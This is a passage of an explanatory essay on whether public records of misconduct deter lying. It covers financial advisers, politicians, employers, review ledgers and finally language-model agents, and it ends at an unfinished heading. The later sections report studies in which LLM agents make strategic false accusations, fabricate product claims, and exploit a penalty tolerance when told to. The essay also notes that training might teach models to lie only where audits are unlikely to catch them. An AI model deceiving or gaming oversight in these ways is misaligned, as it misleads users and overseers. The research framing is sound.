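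Ye and Steinhardt ran simulations in which marketing agents competed for users' votes, chatbots competed for customers, and fishing companies shared a lake. Half of the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents were models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others had instructions to win at all costs, sometimes with hints or explicit orders to abuse the reporting system.

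At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone accused. The fine-tuned agents started making false accusations without prompting, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same models mostly made accurate accusations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the accurate accusations were strategic too, since removing companies that overfished protected an agent's own catch.

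They then compared five rules by how well each removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A value of 1 means the rule did no better than chance. These are the results for the fine-tuned agents.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each accusation first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
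| Score with equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Score with escalating weights | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. Removing false accusers worked best in five of the six cases where the instructions hinted at or ordered abuse, because the bad agents lied so often that they were soon removed. But this rule also removed good agents for honest mistakes.

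These results are good evidence that a score protects the platform from unreliable reporters. They are much weaker evidence of deterrence, because the comparison measures which agents the platform removed and how much checking it did, not whether agents made fewer false accusations for fear of a lower score. Under the scoring rules, an agent that makes a false accusation loses only some influence over later checks. Making accusations is free, so an agent whose accusations count for almost nothing has no reason to stop. It also has little reason to reform, because after ten valid and ten false accusations, an agent under the escalating rule would need 320 more valid ones in a row to get back to a newcomer's score.

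Ye and Steinhardt also found that the rate of false accusations under the simplest rule did not change significantly with the number of competitors. They suggest that false accusations may always be worthwhile, or that current models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to how strong the competition is.

### Erasing an entry

An agent that can pay to have an entry removed will never lose more from it than the price of removal. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a lie gains the agent 10 and has a 20 per cent chance of producing an entry. If the agent can erase the entry at once, erasure must cost at least 50 for the ledger to deter the lie, however badly readers would treat an agent with an entry.

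Readers who know that entries can be erased will also trust clean records less. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies online sellers who get bad reviews deleted by bribing customers or threatening to sue them. Good products cost the seller more than bad ones, and each customer chooses between a large and a small order. Honest sellers always supply good products and never erase reviews, while strategic sellers do whatever is most profitable. Customers see the remaining reviews, but not how many the seller has erased or how long he has been in business.

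| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Good products | Seller 1, customer 1 | Seller −0.5, customer 0.7 |
| Bad products | Seller 1.5, customer −0.7 | Seller 0, customer 0 |

Suppose erasing a review costs 0.1 and the seller's discount factor is 0.9. Customers place a large order if they expect good products at least 70 per cent of the time. If they knew a seller was strategic, he would always supply bad products and earn nothing.

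A strategic seller can always supply bad products and erase the review, which leaves his record unchanged. Compared with supplying good products, this saves him 0.5 and costs him 0.1. He will therefore supply good products only if one more good review raises the value of his future business by at least 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The most he can earn is 1.4 per period, by selling bad products to trusting customers and erasing every review. That is worth 14 in total, so he will never collect more than 31 good reviews, and a customer who sees 32 can be sure that the seller is honest.

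A short record looks more suspicious when sellers stay in business longer. Suppose that 95 per cent of sellers are honest and that a seller stays in business for 1,000 periods on average. At any time, only about 3 per cent of the honest sellers have fewer than 32 reviews, because the rest have been in business too long. Strategic sellers can stay below 32 for their whole careers. If they all do, only 37 per cent of the sellers with fewer than 32 reviews are honest. Pei shows that long-lived strategic sellers rarely supply good products at the record lengths where customers are likely to find them, so customers would not trust any seller with a short record.

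Some strategic sellers therefore have to reveal themselves early by getting a bad review, which makes the remaining short records look better. A seller who does this earns nothing afterwards, so he would be willing to do it only if trying to build a good record were also worth almost nothing. Pei proves that a strategic seller's payoff in every equilibrium approaches zero as the expected time in business grows, even if strategic sellers are very rare. In the example, if only 1 per cent of sellers were strategic, an average career of about 1,340 periods would be enough to push the honest share of sellers with short records below 70 per cent.

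Customers' slow learning also hurts honest sellers. If customers distrusted a seller until his 32nd review and trusted him fully afterwards, that trust would be worth only 3 per cent as much to him as permanent trust from the start. A seller's promise never to cheat or erase a review is therefore worth little to him, even if nearly all sellers would keep it.

It matters here whether an agent discounts the future because of impatience or because the relationship might end, though it made no difference in the deterrence condition. If the average career lasted only 100 periods and the discount factor were still 0.9, 28 per cent of honest sellers would have fewer than 32 reviews. They would make up 84 per cent of all sellers with short records, so customers could trust the group.

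Customers lose very little from this because most of the sellers they meet are honest and have long records that show it. Pei finds that in the long run customers do about as well as they would if they knew each seller's type.

Hiding part of the record may not help. Pei also lets honest sellers commit to showing only some of their reviews, such as every second one, so that new sellers look less suspicious by comparison. If fewer than 70 per cent of sellers in the example were honest, no such policy would restore the strategic sellers' payoff. If 95 per cent were honest, customers who saw no reviews would place large orders with everyone, so sellers would be better off without a ledger than with one they could edit.

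Evidence from eBay fits the model in some respects. Pei cites Livingston (2005), who found that sales depend mostly on how many good reviews a seller has, and Nosko and Tadelis (2015), who found that 99.3 per cent of reviews are positive although many more customers complain to customer service. But customers may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or cannot be bothered to write a review, which would produce much the same ledger without any erasure.

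### Starting again under a new name

An agent that cannot erase its record may be able to abandon it. A seller can open a new account. A language-model agent's identity is arguably unstable anyway, and its operator can register it again under another name. An entry then harms the agent no more than starting over would, which is no harm at all if readers treat newcomers as well as established agents.

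Friedman and Resnick (2001) show in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that a community can sustain a good deal of cooperation even when members can easily change their names, if newcomers have to accept poor treatment for a while before others trust them. A cheat who changes his name has to go through this again, but honest newcomers have to go through it too.

Suppose again that a lie gains 10 and produces an entry 20 per cent of the time, with a discount factor of 0.9. A trusted agent earns 20 per episode, and a newcomer earns nothing during probation. A liar who gets an entry changes its name and goes back on probation. If probation lasts three episodes, the expected loss is 9.8, slightly too little to deter the lie. If it lasts four, the expected loss is 12.4, which is enough. Honest newcomers therefore have to go without trust for four episodes, because readers cannot tell them from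 returning liars. If the discount factor reflects a 10 per cent chance of leaving after each episode, and newcomers replace everyone who leaves, about a third of the community is on probation at any time.

Better audits would reduce this burden on honest newcomers. If every lie produced an entry, a probation of one episode would be enough. The burden comes from both the auditor's failure to catch liars and the ease of changing names.

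Friedman and Resnick prove that when players make occasional mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population does significantly better than making newcomers earn trust. A community could instead welcome newcomers and threaten to stop doing so if anyone cheated, but in a large community someone would soon break the rules by mistake and trigger the threat.

They also consider charging for new names. In the example, a fee of about 56 would deter liars from starting again, so readers could trust newcomers at once. Honest agents who expected to earn 20 per episode would gladly pay it, but the fee would keep out anyone who expected to earn less than about 5.6 per episode, even if they were honest. Another option is to give each person one free pseudonym that they cannot replace, though somebody would have to make sure that nobody got two. Readers would not need to know who the person was, only that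 a marked agent could not return with a clean record.

### Inventing entries

When names are easy to create, one person can also invent entries by posing as many reviewers. ERC-8004 is a public registry in which software agents can have an identity and anyone can leave feedback about them. It runs on blockchains, which are databases that no single organization controls, and it launched on Ethereum in January 2026. Its designers wanted to help agents from different organizations decide whether to trust one another before doing business.

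*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all of which registered within eight hours. About two months later, only 628 had any feedback. They had received 980 items of feedback from 197 addresses, but a single address had left 645 of those items, mostly under labels for trust or for whether the agent was online. Only 13 addresses had rated more than one agent. Liu concludes that a few automated monitoring services produced most of the feedback, and does not claim that they acted dishonestly.

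In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the registry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base until mid-May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of pushing an average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
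| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A reviewer does not have to show that they have dealt with the agent. At least 98.7 per cent of the feedback on each chain came without proof of payment or a link to a task. The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only the address, so an owner can get round the ban by using a new wallet.

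The registry's built-in summary is a simple average of the ratings that a reader selects, and it accepts numbers far outside any normal scale. If an agent has nine ratings with an average of 95, one rating of −355 brings the average down to 50. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but several ratings together could still distort the average. Raising the average of nine ratings from 70 to 90 takes 18 new ratings of 100, which would cost about 5 cents on Base. A single top rating, costing about a quarter of a cent, could lift the median agent's average there past 90. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents.

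These costs show how easy manipulation is, but the evidence that it has happened is less direct. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded from the same source. This doesn't prove that one person controlled them, since an exchange may be the first to fund many unrelated customers' wallets. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing. Removing the flagged feedback lowered the remaining scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so the suspicious reviews didn't always inflate scores.

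According to the registry's specification, fake reviewers can distort an unfiltered average, and readers should choose whose feedback to count. A reader with a list of reliable reviewers could still learn something from the ledger, but Xiong and colleagues found no working system for judging reviewers. They did not investigate whether anyone used the scores to choose agents.

On the two cheaper chains, a rival can spoil an honest agent's record for less than a cent, and a dishonest agent can drown out its bad reviews with fake good ones just as cheaply. Readers who understand this have good reason to ignore the unfiltered scores, and if they do, the scores won't deter misreports.

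Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the average, limiting the influence of each group of related wallets, and requiring proof of a real transaction. An owner could still pay himself from a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee, so they also suggest making influence more expensive, for instance by requiring a deposit that reviewers forfeit if someone successfully disputes their feedback. A deposit might also put off honest reviewers, and on Ethereum fewer than one agent in twenty had any feedback even when leaving it cost about 5 cents.

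## Public disclosure without a fixed penalty

Readers can safely ignore a score that anyone can fake for less than a cent. Other public records are much harder to fake because a regulator, a court or a news organization vouches for each entry. But often no rule sets the penalty for an entry, so how much an agent loses depends on who sees the record and how they respond.

Researchers have studied this kind of publicity for financial advisers, politicians, employers and sex offenders. The studies of employers and sex offenders concern violations other than misreports, so they are relevant to a ledger of misreports only if audiences respond similarly to both.

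### Financial advisers who move to a tolerant firm

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that Congress has authorized to protect investors, runs BrokerCheck, a public database that lists customer complaints, regulatory actions and criminal cases against each American financial adviser. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used BrokerCheck to follow about 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015.

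Many of these disclosures do not indicate wrongdoing. In the working paper that preceded the article, Egan and colleagues therefore count only six of the 23 categories as misconduct, including complaints settled with the customer and final rulings by regulators. About a third of the disputes they analysed involved misrepresentation or the omission of key facts, so the database is partly a ledger of misreports. In an average year, 0.6 per cent of advisers receive a misconduct entry, and about 7 per cent have one on record. The median settlement is $40,000.

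Misconduct is concentrated among a few advisers. If everyone ran the same risk, about 2 per cent of those with one entry would get another. In the working paper, 27 per cent of currently registered advisers with a record had at least two entries, and the figure in the published article is roughly one third. Medical malpractice claims are about as common per year, but they eventually affect more than half of American doctors. A client can therefore learn more about an adviser from an entry than a patient can learn about a doctor from a malpractice claim.

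Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to get a new entry, even when compared within the same firm, county and year. Their chance of another entry was 11 per cent one year after the first, about 4 per cent after five years and 1.5 per cent after nine. Some early repeats may be complaints about the same events that arrived in different years, but this is a less plausible explanation for the difference after nine years. By a rough estimate, advisers who already had a record were responsible for more than a third of new misconduct. Customers could have avoided much of it by checking the database.

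Employers responded to misconduct. About half of the advisers who received an entry had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers, and those whose misconduct led to larger damages were more likely to leave. But 44 per cent of the advisers who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. In total, about 72 per cent of advisers with a new entry either stayed at their firm or soon joined another.

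In a 2016 version of the paper, Egan and colleagues report that the new firms paid about 10 per cent less, although pay data were available for only some firms. The new firms also employed more advisers with misconduct records and were less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct. Advisers who change jobs after misconduct might differ from other job changers in ways unrelated to their records, so Egan and colleagues also looked at firms that had closed, where everyone had to find new work. They found similar results.

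Tolerant firms, which hire advisers despite an entry on their record, limit what an entry can cost. Suppose an adviser earns 100 a year and could earn 60 outside the industry. If no firm hired advisers with an entry, an entry would cost 40 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 20 per cent chance that misconduct leads to an entry, the threat would deter any misconduct that gains the adviser less than 72. If tolerant firms pay 90, an entry costs only 10 a year, and the threat deters only misconduct that gains the adviser less than 18. These figures ignore fines and time out of work. The adviser also has less to fear from a second entry, because the new employer is less likely to respond to it.

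Egan and colleagues suggest that firms that tolerate misconduct can still find customers because some people don't know that the database exists or can't interpret it. This would let certain firms "specialize" in misconduct while others use a clean reputation to attract better-informed customers. Misconduct is more common at firms that advise ordinary households than at those that do not. It is also 19 per cent more common in counties with below-average incomes and education than elsewhere. This pattern fits their explanation, but does not show that the customers who were harmed had failed to check the record. Misconduct might also be more common in these counties because customers there buy different products.

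The study's main weakness as evidence about publicity is that it has no comparison with a similar industry whose records are private. An adviser's employer would often learn of misconduct even if records were private, and might dismiss the adviser for it. One of the six misconduct categories is leaving a job after allegations, so part of the link between entries and job loss is true by definition. The study shows what happens to advisers with misconduct entries, but not how many others behave well because BrokerCheck is public.

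### Legislators who received a warning

An experiment on American politicians comes closer to measuring the deterrence of lying. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, rates politicians' statements on a scale from "true" to "pants on fire". In *The Effect of Fact‐Checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) randomly assigned 1,169 state legislators, from nine states with a local PolitiFact affiliate, to three groups before the November 2012 election.

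One group of legislators received three letters about the risk of being fact-checked. The letters said PolitiFact was active in the legislator's state, described what a bad rating might do to a political career, and included two "pants on fire" articles from another state. They also said that lying endangers politicians' careers, but "only when those lies are exposed". A second group received letters that mentioned only a study of political accuracy, and the rest received no letters. These last two groups did not differ significantly, so Nyhan and Reifler combined them and compared them with the legislators they had warned.

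| Between late August and election day | Warned legislators | All others |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Accuracy questioned in other media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warning seems to have more than halved the criticism, but the result depends on about six people. If the warning had no effect, about 11 of the roughly 390 warned legislators would have attracted criticism. For the combined measure, Nyhan and Reifler report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test, which checks only for a reduction in criticism. A two-sided test would give about 0.056. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a one-sided value just below 0.07.

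It is also unclear whether the warned legislators lied less. They received about as much news coverage as the others and were about as likely to get any PolitiFact rating, so they do not seem to have kept quiet. But Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that the warned legislators may have made fewer claims specific enough to check. Nyhan and Reifler did not code the legislators' statements directly, and journalists checked very few of them. Only 26 of the 1,169 legislators received a PolitiFact rating in those eleven weeks.

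Every legislator in the experiment, warned or not, was in a state with an active fact-checker. The experiment therefore measures the effect of drawing attention to an existing threat, not of introducing fact-checks. Similarly, a ledger may not deter an agent who rarely thinks about it, even if an entry would be damaging. A ledger might deter more lies if its keeper regularly reminded people that they were on it, though the letters may have worked partly because they were unusual. Nyhan and Reifler found no significant effect of the letters on bad ratings after the election.

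### Voters who accept the correction

The warned legislators had reason to worry about their reputations if voters would punish them for lying. Experiments suggest that voters often don't punish a politician for a false statement, even when they accept that it was false.

*Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017) tested this in November 2015, when Donald Trump was competing for the Republican nomination. Participants rated their belief in four false and four true statements he had made. Some knew that the statements were Trump's, while others saw no source. Everyone then read short explanations, based on non-partisan sources, of why each statement was true or false, and rated the statements again either immediately or a week later.

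Trump's supporters believed the false statements less after the corrections, as did other Republicans and Democrats. Belief in the statements partly recovered over the next week but stayed below its original level. The supporters became only slightly less likely to say they would vote for him. Swire and colleagues attribute this small drop to ordinary fluctuation, because it did not depend on whether participants had seen the statements under his name. Republicans who changed their beliefs more did not change their voting intentions more. Democrats who lost more belief in his false statements did become less favourable to him over the week, but most of them were not going to vote for him anyway.

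A voter may forgive a favoured candidate because abandoning him would help someone she likes less, which is also why the politician in an earlier section forgives her only well-informed official. This is not a complete explanation here, because 13 other Republicans were still in the race and a disappointed supporter could have switched to one of them.

The design may also have made Trump look better than a record of lies alone would have, because participants learned that half of his eight statements were true. Anyone who had expected him to be wrong more often would have had no reason to think less of him. He was already famous, and fact-checkers had found him unusually inaccurate, so four more errors may not have changed anyone's view of his honesty. The participants were also paid volunteers from an online platform rather than a representative sample of voters.

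Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020), in *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, studied 2,480 voters in five French regions where the extreme right was traditionally strong. The study took place in March 2017, during the presidential campaign of the extreme-right candidate Marine Le Pen. One group read statements by Le Pen about immigration that contained false or misleading figures. A second group read the same statements followed by official figures, a third read only the official figures, and a control group read nothing.

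| Compared with the control group | Le Pen's statements | Statements and official figures | Official figures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the facts | Further from the truth | Closer to the truth | Closer to the truth |
| Intention to vote for Le Pen | Up 5 points | Up 5 points | No decrease |
| Belief that refugees come for economic reasons | Up 13 points | Up 7 points | No significant change |
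| Agreement with Le Pen on immigration policy | Up 5 points | No significant change | No significant change |

Voters who saw the corrections trusted the official figures more than Le Pen's and mostly learned them. The corrections also weakened her argument's effect on their views of refugees. But correcting her did not reduce her gain in support in this experiment.

Barrera and colleagues think the main reason is that reading about immigration made voters see it as more important, which helped the candidate who campaigned on it. Among voters who had overestimated migrant unemployment, support for Le Pen rose by 8 points after her statements alone, 7 after the statements with corrections, and 5 after the official figures alone.

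If this explanation is right, Le Pen may have gained less by lying than it seems. The deterrence condition compares lying with telling the truth, not with staying silent, and she might have won much of the same support by talking about immigration accurately. The experiment can't settle this because no group read her argument with correct figures. It shows that a fact-check does not remove the benefit of making the false statement, but not how much of that benefit depends on the statement being false.

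Both experiments measured what people said they would do, usually soon after reading a few statements. Barrera and colleagues expect the effects on voting to fade and to be smaller in a real election. Neither experiment tested what happens when voters hear for years that a politician is a liar.

### Why politicians might fear the record anyway

Whether a legislator lies depends partly on how much harm they expect from an entry in the ledger, and they may overestimate how much voters care. Nyhan and Reifler encouraged this fear by asking in their letters whether legislators would lose their seats over false statements. If the fear is mistaken, it should fade as politicians learn that colleagues with bad ratings keep winning. Duffy and colleagues' trustees were in a similar position because they could not see how rarely investors paid to look at the record.

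The fear may also be justified for state legislators even if it would not be for Trump or Le Pen. Newspapers rarely write about state legislators, so one bad rating can make up much of what voters hear about them. Voters also know less about them, so a rating can change their beliefs more. Legislators have less money than members of Congress to repair the damage with advertisements, and in a close election, losing even a few votes can defeat them.

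However, most of the legislators in the experiment were probably not in close elections. On average, they had won about 71 per cent of the vote in their previous election. A politician with such a large majority could lose many votes without losing the seat, so fear of defeat in a general election is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A legislator's party colleagues and opponents read fact-checks, as voters do. Nyhan and Reifler mention that a bad rating could hurt a legislator's chances of joining the party leadership or winning higher office. Colleagues can choose someone else for such a position without giving up their party's seat. An opponent has even less reason to overlook the rating, because repeating it in an advertisement may win votes. The threat of publicity can therefore be credible even if the legislator's own supporters would never act on a bad rating.

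People who work in politics disagree about how serious a threat fact-checking is. Nyhan and Reifler quote a presidential candidate's pollster who said, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers." They also quote a Republican media consultant who said that fact-checking was leaving less and less room for nonsense in advertisements.

The warning letters may have worked not only through fear but also by reminding legislators that people are supposed to tell the truth, because they described lying as something that ends careers. In terms of the deterrence condition, this reminder could have raised the legislators' own cost of lying instead of their estimate of D. The neutral letters control for the feeling of being watched, but not for this reminder. Only 21 per cent of legislators returned the acknowledgement card enclosed with the warning, compared with 34 per cent of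 those who got the neutral letter, which suggests that the warning irritated some of them but does not show whether they were afraid.

### Employers who read about a neighbour's fine

Publicity about workplace safety seems to have had a much larger effect, although these cases concern dangerous workplaces rather than false reports. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about facilities that had broken its rules. According to *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, the policy applied to fines of at least $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local news outlets and industry publications.

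*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this kind of cutoff to estimate the effect of publicity. A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first qualifies for a press release. If other facilities near the first factory then improve more than those near the second, the press release is a likely cause.

Johnson found that after a press release, other facilities complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much. JLC's *Study*, a report in the construction trade press, puts the improvement among other facilities at 73 per cent.

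In an earlier draft, Johnson distinguishes the effect of publicity on the publicized firm from its effect on other firms that want to avoid publicity. The improvement at other facilities is the second effect, which corresponds to deterring a first entry in a ledger. The BrokerCheck data could not isolate that deterrence.

The method assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff. The result would be misleading if, for example, inspectors raised fines above the cutoff in places where they expected publicity to help most. The result also applies most directly to violations with fines near the cutoff. Much smaller violations might not interest journalists or their readers.

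Johnson's evidence suggests that nearby firms improved because they feared their workers' responses to bad publicity, which can be costly, rather than because the press release led them to expect an inspection and a large fine. A worker who learns that a factory is dangerous has a personal reason to demand better conditions or to work elsewhere. This avoids the difficulty with records shared among strangers, because nobody has to punish the employer for the sake of future workers.

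If the effect comes through workers, it depends on whether they hear the news and can act on it. In an article about the study, the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect of press releases. Johnson suggests studying whether social media could spread the information where local news is scarce.

### Showing a record to the police or to everyone

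American sex offender laws give the police and the public information about the same people for different purposes. Prescott explains that legislators introduced registration so that the police could supervise known offenders and catch them if necessary, and public notification so that potential victims could watch for and avoid them. Neither policy had the stated purpose of deterring people without a record.

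Prescott and Rockoff found signs that notification deters first offences but encourages repeat ones, while registration reduces offences against local victims. Registration informs the police, who can watch a known offender more closely, while notification informs neighbours and employers, who can exclude the offender socially and economically. They may keep doing so however well the offender behaves, which leaves the offender with little to lose by reoffending.

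Public notification can therefore reduce crime overall when a register is new but increase it as the register grows. Suppose people not on the register commit 100 offences a year, and notification cuts this by 10 per cent. Suppose also that each 1,000 people on the register commit 30 offences a year, and notification raises this by 20 per cent. With 1,000 people on the register, notification prevents 10 offences and causes 6. With 2,000, it still prevents 10 but causes 12.

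According to ScienceBlog, adding public notification to an average state's registration law slightly increases the total number of reported sex crimes. But Prescott and Rockoff also write that notification appears to reduce crime. Both statements can be true if deterrence has the larger effect in some states and reoffending has the larger effect in others.

The evidence for this division is indirect. Prescott and Rockoff studied reported offences, and in the working-paper version they say their results fit a model that has both effects. Following individual offenders before and after their names became public would give stronger evidence. Notification laws might also change how willing victims are to report an offence, or which offences they report. States did not adopt these laws at random, so other changes in the same states could have affected the results.

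### How many readers have to be tolerant

The effects of these records depend on what readers can withhold and whether the marked agent can find others who will not withhold it.

| Record | Readers who can respond | What they can withhold | Where a marked agent can turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser database | Employers and customers | Jobs and business | Tolerant firms and customers who do not check |
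| Fact-checks | Voters and party colleagues | Votes and promotion | Loyal supporters |
| Safety press releases | Workers | Their labour | Workers who have not heard or have little choice |
| Police register | Police | Little, but they can watch more closely | Places where the police do not know them |
| Public notification | Neighbours and employers | Company and work | People who do not check or do not mind |

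An agent who needs only one partner is hard to deter this way, because an entry can be almost harmless even if few readers tolerate it. If 5 per cent of firms are willing to hire a marked adviser, an adviser who applies to 20 firms chosen at random has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. With the same share of tolerant readers, an entry can be ruinous to an agent who needs many partners. If only 5 per cent of workers were willing to work at a marked factory, it would need about 2,000 applicants to fill 100 jobs.

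A politician falls in between. They need many voters who tolerate lying, but in a safe seat they may have more than enough. Readers who strongly oppose lying make no difference if they were never going to vote for that politician. A fact-check matters more when it reaches undecided voters, or the few colleagues who decide whether the politician gets a better job.

The number of readers who would shun an agent with a bad record is therefore a poor predictor of deterrence. Advisers with misconduct records could still find work even if most financial firms refused to hire them. A small group can also deter an agent who depends on it. OSHA's press releases could deter a factory without changing the general public's opinion if the workers it depended on were paying attention.

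Such comparisons are only suggestive, because the agents, offences and research methods also differ. Repairing a dangerous machine may be easier for a factory than giving up a popular false claim is for a politician. OSHA could also impose further fines, whereas PolitiFact could not.

Egan and colleagues suggest making the market for financial advice more transparent and directing policies at unsophisticated customers. One possibility would be to show customers who look up only a firm how many of its advisers have misconduct records. Firms that hired advisers with records would then risk losing customers, and an adviser considering misconduct would have fewer firms to move to afterwards. But this would also make it harder for advisers with records who now behave honestly to find jobs. Unless customers or firms could tell which advisers had reformed, better publicity might deter more first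 offences while giving advisers with records less reason to change.

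## Language-model agents with recorded lies

A financial adviser who receives a misconduct entry usually knows what it was for and bears many of the consequences himself. Neither is certain for a language-model agent, a program in which an AI model such as GPT or Claude reads text and decides what to do next. The agent may not remember its last report, and its operator, the person or company that runs it, can replace it with an identical copy that has no record.

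### Reading, training and replacement

A record could change what such agents report in three ways. The simplest is for the agent to read it. An operator or platform can include past entries and their consequences in the model's context, the text it receives before it responds. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so the effect lasts only as long as the text remains in the context.

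Developers could instead train the model on the outcomes, which changes its weights so that conduct with a high reward becomes more common. Suppose again that a lie gains 10 and has a 20 per cent chance of producing an entry. Training then discourages the lie only if each entry reduces the reward by more than 50. If the loss comes in later episodes, developers have to count it against the lie that caused it, or training will encourage lies that are unprofitable in the long run. Training may also teach the model to lie only where audits are unlikely to catch it.

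Operators could also stop using agents with entries. A pool might contain 500 honest agents, each with a 2 per cent chance of an entry per episode, and 500 liars, each with a 30 per cent chance. If operators retire every agent that gets an entry, the liars' share of the pool falls from 50 to 16 per cent in five episodes, even though no agent has changed its conduct.

The experiments below test what agents do with information in their context, but not how training or operators' decisions would change the results.

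### A market that penalizes complaints

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built a simulated market from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Thirty language-model merchants competed over several rounds. In each round, a merchant saw some of its product's true features, its rivals' listings, and its own star rating and sales, then rewrote its listing. Adding a feature that the catalogue did not support counted as fabrication, but guessing a true one did not.

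Asking merchants to be honest had little effect. In a separate test with six wordings of the request, 43 to 93 per cent of the features that merchants added were false, compared with 82 to 99 per cent without the request. These merchants were under strong pressure to lie, because their instructions also said that their only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness.

The platform in the main experiment did not know which claims were true. It saw only the share of buyers who complained, and some satisfied buyers complained by mistake. After each round, it reduced the merchant's reputation by

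c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. Reputation also recovered gradually. Under the market's rules, a merchant with a lower reputation sold less, so the penalty did not depend on anyone's willingness to punish.

The tolerance τ protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. About 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complained, and the platform ignored complaint rates up to 7.5 per cent. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89 per cent without the tolerance and between 91 and 96 per cent under four other penalty rules.

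The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for merchants with good ratings. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinize trusted merchants less and so complain less often when one misleads them. With λ at about 3.6, the same excess of complaints lowers the reputation of a merchant with a perfect rating 4.6 times as much as that of a merchant with the lowest rating. The platform has no count of misled buyers who don't complain, so the size of λ depends on an assumption about them.

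A tolerance also permits some lying. If only 30 per cent of misled buyers complained, a merchant could fabricate about a tenth of the features it added without penalty. But when the experimenters explained the tolerance to the models and told them to exploit it, the models fabricated 47 to 77 per cent of the features they added, and their reputations collapsed.

### A loss without an explanation

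The penalty can protect buyers even if merchants keep lying, because merchants with low ratings sell less. Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the market to find out whether the penalty also deterred lies.

| Version | Fabrication lowers reputation | Extra text in the context |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Neutral note |
| C | Yes | Neutral note |
| D | Yes | Note about the fall in reputation and sales |

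After their reputation fell, merchants in D received a note saying that whatever they had changed in their last listing was hurting them and that they should reverse it. In the same rounds, the corresponding merchants in B and C received the neutral note, a placebo asking them to review the wording and organization of their listings.

The placebo changed the fabrication rate by at most 4 percentage points. The penalty alone, which is the difference between B and C, had almost no effect. Merchants in C could see their reputation and sales, and they kept fabricating even though they lost both by doing so.

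Fabrication fell sharply in D, but it returned whenever a merchant's reputation recovered. Yang and colleagues therefore tried keeping a reminder in the context for the rest of the run after a merchant's reputation first fell. Fabrication was then about 60 percentage points lower than in B for the two models that fabricated most, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the reduction lasted. It was 17 to 34 points lower for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

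The result for C shows that a penalty can be real and visible without deterring anyone. The deterrence condition assumes that an agent knows roughly how much an entry will hurt it. These merchants knew that sales depended on reputation, but their instructions did not include the fact that fabrication lowered reputation. A merchant whose sales fell could just as easily blame a rival's more attractive listing and respond by inventing more features.

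Ignorance of the rule explains only part of this. In another test, merchants read in every round's prompt that unsupported claims led to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. They often mentioned this connection in their written reasoning, but the fabrication rate stayed near 50 per cent, compared with 6 to 31 per cent when they had the note from D. Of the six requests for honesty, only the one that warned of the penalty made a large difference, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

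Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants with the note became honest out of self-interest, but the merchants may have been following an instruction, since the note gave both the cause of the loss and a remedy. A version of the note that appeared in every round made merchants honest even when they lost nothing by fabricating. Testing whether the loss itself deters fabrication would require a note that reports the fall in sales without giving a cause or a remedy.

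The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at connecting a loss with the lie that caused it. In the main market, the simulated buyers followed a fixed rule and did not learn from bad purchases. In a separate test with language models as buyers, each model preferred a listing with one invented feature to an honest one at least 80 per cent of the time, but these buyers saw only features and prices and could not check claims.

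### Ten rounds with every broken promise in view

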